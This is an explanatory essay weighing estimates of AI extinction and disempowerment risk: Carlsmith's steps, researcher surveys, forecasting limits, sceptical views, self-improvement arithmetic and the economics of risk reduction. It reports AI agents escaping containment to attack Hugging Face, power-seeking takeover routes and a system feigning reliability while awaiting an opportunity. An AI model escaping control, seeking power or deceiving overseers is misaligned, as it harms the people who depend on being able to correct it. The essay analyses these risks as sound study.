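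Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* denies that any theorist can work out which future is best. It draws on Mill's idea that people discover what is worth wanting through "experiments in living", and argues that variety matters mainly because it makes such discoveries possible. If that is right, an AI that calculated the ideal life and produced it everywhere would end the experiments that could have shown its calculation was wrong. The argument is less convincing as an objection to all theorising, because we can know without trying them that some futures, such as one full of torture, would be terrible.

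### Fixing one set of values for ever

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but not once it has set. He worries about value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes permanent. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three claims behind this worry contentious: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that early plasticity tends to give way to rigidity.

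Advanced AI might make it easier than ever to lock in one set of values. Past rulers died, and their successors often had other ideas. An AI could last indefinitely, make exact copies of itself, and stop anyone from teaching different values. If someone had locked in the values of a European king in 1700, slavery might still be widespread.

Lock-in would preserve good values as well as bad ones, though. Suppose that in each generation, a society that is wrong about some moral question has a chance c of correcting itself, and a society that is right has a chance d of going wrong. In the long run, it is right for a fraction

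c ÷ (c + d)

of the time. If c is 5% and d is 1%, that is about 83%, so permanently fixing today's answer would do better only if we were more than 83% sure it was right. If values simply drifted, with c equal to d, we would need to be only a little more than 50% sure. Whether lock-in would be harmful therefore depends partly on whether reflection improves values over time, which *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* thinks MacAskill has not shown.

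*Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes MacAskill's alternative, which he calls viatopia, as a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future without first deciding what that future is. Such a society would presumably keep many options open and avoid handing control to one person or theory. An AI certain of utilitarianism would be a poor guardian for it, because the AI would have no reason to let people go on arguing.

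Some protections are useful only if they last. If people kept 0.01% of the universe only until the majority changed its mind, they could lose it in any century. A society might therefore fix a few rules permanently, such as a ban on killing people or taking their share, and leave everything else open to revision. It would still have to decide who counted as a person, and a mistake might exclude most of the minds that would ever live from protection.

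## How likely are these outcomes?

The outcomes described so far differ too much for a single number to cover them all, though people often give one for the danger from AI. Everyone might die, a few people might survive in shelters, or eight billion comfortable people might lose their say over the future. An estimate is of little use unless we know which of these outcomes it covers, by what date, and on what conditions.

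### What the number refers to

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing to build systems they could not fully control. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed that the danger was real. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The article's summary gives the period as "this decade", which would end in about 2030 instead of 2036.

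Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be similarly bad. He treats a risk as a product,

R = H × E × V,

where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable that is. Extinction exposes every human life from then on. But Benthall points out that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was warning about something else when he told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. Chickens are in no danger of dying out. Hinton was talking about domination, and evidence that AI could help someone design a deadly virus tells us little about whether machines could rule us.

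Marks's phrase makes sense for permanent slavery, which few people would think much better than extinction, but it is vague in milder cases. Someone who thinks it would be a catastrophe for a contented humanity to be confined to Earth will give a higher probability than someone who doesn't, even if they agree about everything that will happen. Other warnings from the same week were about different outcomes. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk", in the very near term, of an irreversible loss of control, which people might survive.

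The dates and conditions attached to an estimate matter as much as the outcome it describes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If the risk were the same every year, Williams's figure would come to about 33% a year and Hubinger's to about 1%. Greenblatt's 25% for extinction assumes that AIs have already taken over, so someone who thought a takeover had a 20% chance would multiply the two to get a 5% chance of extinction following a takeover.

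### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021) divides the route to catastrophe into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power in the real world: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
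3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

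Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

A year later, Carlsmith raised his total to over 10%. Moderate changes to the probabilities of the steps can change the total a lot. Replacing his numbers with 80%, 90%, 60%, 80%, 60% and 95% gives a total of about 20%. Reviewers who worked through the same steps reached totals from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares).

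Yudkowsky has long objected to estimates that multiply the probabilities of a series of steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to only 11%, even though each 80% sounds cautious. He thinks people also forget to update each step's probability on the earlier steps having happened. If we assume that step 3 has happened, for example, we are imagining a world in which safe systems are hard to build, so step 4 should look more likely than it does today.

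Soares adds that we can reverse the calculation. If a good future requires six things to go right, each with an 80% chance, then the chance of a good future is only 26%. So the estimate depends partly on whether we list the steps towards disaster or the steps towards safety.

Carlsmith's steps also describe only one kind of route, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. They leave out a dictator with an obedient AI, and an economy that drifts away from people while every machine does as it is told. If there were five routes, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be

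1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

But the routes aren't independent, because nearly all of them need very capable AI. If they tended to occur in the same futures, the total would be closer to 5%. Carlsmith's figure therefore works best as an estimate for one route, and readers can use it to see exactly where they disagree with him.

### What surveys have found

Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016 for AI Impacts, a research group. The group collected the answers for *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

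When asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", researchers gave a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

A year earlier, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median doubled while the mean hardly changed. This can happen because people tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group raises its estimates.

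The answers also depend on the wording. When the 2023 survey asked some researchers about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, the median answer was 10%, twice the median for AI advances in general. Yet losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. In the latest survey, researchers saw a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they didn't see a 50% chance that every occupation would be automatable until 2098.

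The results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of between 40% and 60% to a similar question from the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. People who go to such events are presumably more worried than most.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared experts with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term predictions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. These figures are lower than the researchers' partly because they leave out disempowerment. But the superforecasters have not been good at predicting AI. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical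 Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%.

Newer forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are mostly about timing. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The definition was demanding, requiring the AI to outdo nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

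Estimates are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is much lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. They thought 18 of these had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continues as usual. In this survey, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost.

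### Why none of these is a measurement

A weather forecaster who says there is a 10% chance of rain makes the same kind of forecast hundreds of times, and we can check whether it rains on about a tenth of those days. Nobody can do this for human extinction. Even waiting would teach us little. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 0.1%. If we are still here, the second forecaster looks better by a ratio of only

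0.999 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that a probability can be based on records of similar cases, a theory or personal judgement. Insurers have records of past claims, but humanity has never built a superintelligence. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is too unreliable for governments to base policy on.

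*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, however well they know today's systems, so it is hard to tell whose confidence is justified. This applies to low estimates as well as high ones. Hinton has put the probability at about 50% based on his own impression, and at 10 to 20% after taking other people's opinions into account.

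Agreement between estimates isn't much reassurance either, because people hear one another's numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10% to AI Impacts' question. The models probably picked up the figure from their training data. People who have read for years that the risk is 10% may also be repeating the figure.

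Interviews with insiders also have problems. Palisade Research recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of leading AI companies and has released 12. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he considers absurdly high. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Some cynics think the companies talk about danger to attract rules that would keep out smaller competitors. That may explain some public statements, but it doesn't explain Coxon's resignation well.

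These numbers show that many people who know the technology well don't regard the risk as negligible, and that few researchers are sure of disaster. To learn more than that, we have to look at the reasons behind their estimates.

### Gaps in the basic argument

Grace leads the surveys that many worried people quote, and she has also written one of the best lists of gaps in the argument they rely on. An agent that always does whatever best serves a fixed goal may have a use for every resource it can reach, but one gap she lists is that a system can push towards an outcome quite reliably without being such an agent. She calls these systems weak pseudo-agents and imagines one built from a huge number of reflexes, such as raising its hands to its waist whenever it is in the kitchen. It might tidy a house every day without ever looking for a new way to do it.

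Businesses might well prefer AI systems that don't pursue goals relentlessly. If relentless pursuit of a slightly wrong goal is disastrous on a large scale, it will probably also be annoying on a small scale, and customers will buy something else. Employers already tend to prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways.

Some writers reply that an AI with inconsistent preferences would fix them and become a consistent maximiser. Grace doubts this would happen reliably. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is treating oranges inconsistently and decides to value them the same as pears. Its preferences are still circular. Even if there is some pressure towards consistency, we would need to know how strong it is and how much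 consistency a catastrophe requires.

Grace also suspects that the argument proves too much, because it implies that corporations should have destroyed us by now. A large corporation can do things no individual can, its goals only partly match human welfare, and it can always use more money. The obvious reply is that corporations are made of people, who can refuse an order or call a journalist. Critch's production web is frightening because it no longer includes people who could do this.

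It now looks unlikely that customers will mostly want systems like image generators, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. Grace could picture that future in 2022, but the Los Angeles Times has since described companies using agents to contact suppliers and negotiate contracts. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also looked for new and strange routes to their aim, which a weak pseudo-agent would not do. Grace's question about how goal-directed an AI must be to take over is still open, because a takeover might require much more single-mindedness than those agents showed.

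### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Similarly, even a model that reads X-rays perfectly has to pass trials, work with a hospital's records system and earn doctors' trust. People are especially slow to hand over control in dangerous settings, which gives them time to learn from small accidents.

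Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI can do from how much power it has. The paperclip story assumes that a company would put an AI in charge of vast resources before it had shown any common sense. They argue that a system that kept misreading simple instructions would never be given that much control. Engineers already protect people from dangerous equipment by limiting access, monitoring it constantly and installing switches that cut the power, so safety doesn't have to depend on giving the AI good values. Defenders can also use AI, just as attackers can.

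*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) places views of this sort in a "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over many jobs but civilisation will carry on. It contrasts this doctrine with the views that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest and that nobody will be able to control it. People who hold either of those views expect very fast progress and disagree mainly about control, while Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that progress will be so fast.

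Critics reasonably reply that a system might behave well in small matters because it is waiting for an opportunity, so reliability wouldn't prove that it was safe to give it more responsibility. They also point out that AI companies can use a new model in their own research on the day they finish training it, without waiting for hospitals to adopt it.

Events in 2026 have weakened the normal-technology view in one respect. OpenAI, one of the world's most experienced developers, failed to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which makes it harder to be confident that ordinary controls will hold for much more capable systems. But people discovered and stopped the attack, and OpenAI temporarily paused some training. A minor disaster followed by tighter rules is roughly what we would expect with a normal technology.

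Other parts of the optimistic view have held up so far. Optimists say that even a very strong AI would need people to build and run things in the physical world, and this year's progress in programming and mathematics does little to weaken that claim. The labour-market evidence also fits slow adoption better than sudden replacement of workers, although most of it predates the latest AI agents.

### Would AI improve itself rapidly?

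The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". If he was right, people might have very little time to learn from small accidents. Suppose each doubling of AI ability takes k times as much research effort as the last, and each doubling multiplies the effort available by m, because the new AI does research too. Then each doubling takes k ÷ m times as long as the one before, so the process speeds up if m is greater than k.

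If k is 1.5, m is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, then the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If nothing else got in the way, the whole series would be over in four years. But researchers also need chips for their experiments, and an AI can't double the number of chips by thinking alone. If a shortage of chips reduces m to 1.4, each doubling takes longer than the last and there is no explosion. A fairly small disagreement about bottlenecks can therefore lead to very different forecasts.

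Nobody has a good estimate of how likely these outcomes are. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that can propose and test changes to itself, including changes that make it better at finding further changes. The essay warns that results like this don't by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself with little human help and 2.9% thought it never would.

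OpenAI's agents now complete so many short research tasks that it has become hard to doubt that AI can contribute much to AI research. But choosing which problems are worth months of work is a different skill, and people still do most of it. Many researchers think we should plan for the possibility that AI will rapidly improve itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Hinton and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

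### Which premises divide the two sides

Optimists and pessimists might disagree because they know different facts, expect different things to happen or want different things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied this using 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which has had many prominent guests from both sides. They used language models to break the guests' arguments into premises, then paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one. In 7,526 pairs, the two conclusions couldn't both be true. For these pairs, they looked for the root disagreements, which are those that didn't depend on any other.

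| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides disagree mostly about how AI works and what it will do, and otherwise about definitions. For example, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the risk is exaggerated, and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and thinks that good AIs could help us recover from failures. Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance, and compares controlling a superintelligence forever to building a perpetual motion machine.

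Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and the 7,526 pairs come from fewer than 200 conclusions. Speakers also leave many of their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues used the models to fill in these gaps, so the added values are guesses about what the speakers meant.

An earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute supports the same conclusion. Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people discussed the risk for eight weeks. At the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. Much of the disagreement was about timing. When they considered a broader range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

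The disagreement is mainly about forecasts and causes, which is encouraging because evidence can help settle those. But this may be true only of extinction, which nearly everyone in these debates wants to avoid. Values played a larger part in disagreements in podcast conversations about AI companions, although there were too few of these conversations to rule out chance. Values may also matter more in disagreements about futures where people are safe and content but powerless, since a follower of Bentham and a defender of autonomy could expect the same events and disagree about whether they were good.

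### What it would be worth to reduce a small risk

We may not need a precise probability to decide whether to act. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk a planner should accept on humanity's behalf in return for the wealth that advanced AI could bring. They count two ways for things to go wrong after AI takes over. It may have the wrong goals from the beginning, or it may begin with good ones and be impossible to correct when they turn out to be mistaken. If each has a 30% chance, the total is

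0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%.

Growiec and Prettner's answer depends heavily on how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already well off. In their main example, AI raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and a planner discounts the future at 3% a year. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, the planner should accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction. If wellbeing instead approaches an upper limit as people get richer, which they consider more realistic, the planner should accept only about one chance in 100,000.

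The second figure is less reliable than it seems because it depends on how much people consume today. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive, and their results are consistent with each other only if people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level, we are already so close to the upper limit that AI could make us hardly any better off. If people instead consume 100 times the minimum, the same equations give a tolerable risk of about one in 185, which is nearly 500 times the original figure but still lower than most estimates from AI researchers.

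Growiec and Prettner's results on spending are sturdier. On the assumption that favours taking the gamble, with each doubling of consumption worth the same, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of extinction. In general, the share worth giving up to remove a risk p is about

1 − e^(−20.8p).

Cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth nearly 19% of consumption. Even removing a risk of 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' figure, would be worth about 8%, far more than anyone spends on AI safety. If people consume 100 times the minimum instead of 47,000 times, removing the 10% risk would still be worth about 77%.

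These figures are the most a planner should be willing to pay, and they don't show that anyone can buy the reduction in risk at that price. If researchers don't know how to make AI safe, a trillion dollars might achieve very little, and delaying the technology might achieve more. The calculation also assumes that an AI with the wrong goals would certainly kill everyone at once, which Greenblatt's estimates suggest is too pessimistic. And it compares a risky AI with a guaranteed paradise, which isn't a realistic option. Still, a chance of extinction well below 1% isn't enough on its own to show that preventing it is worth little.
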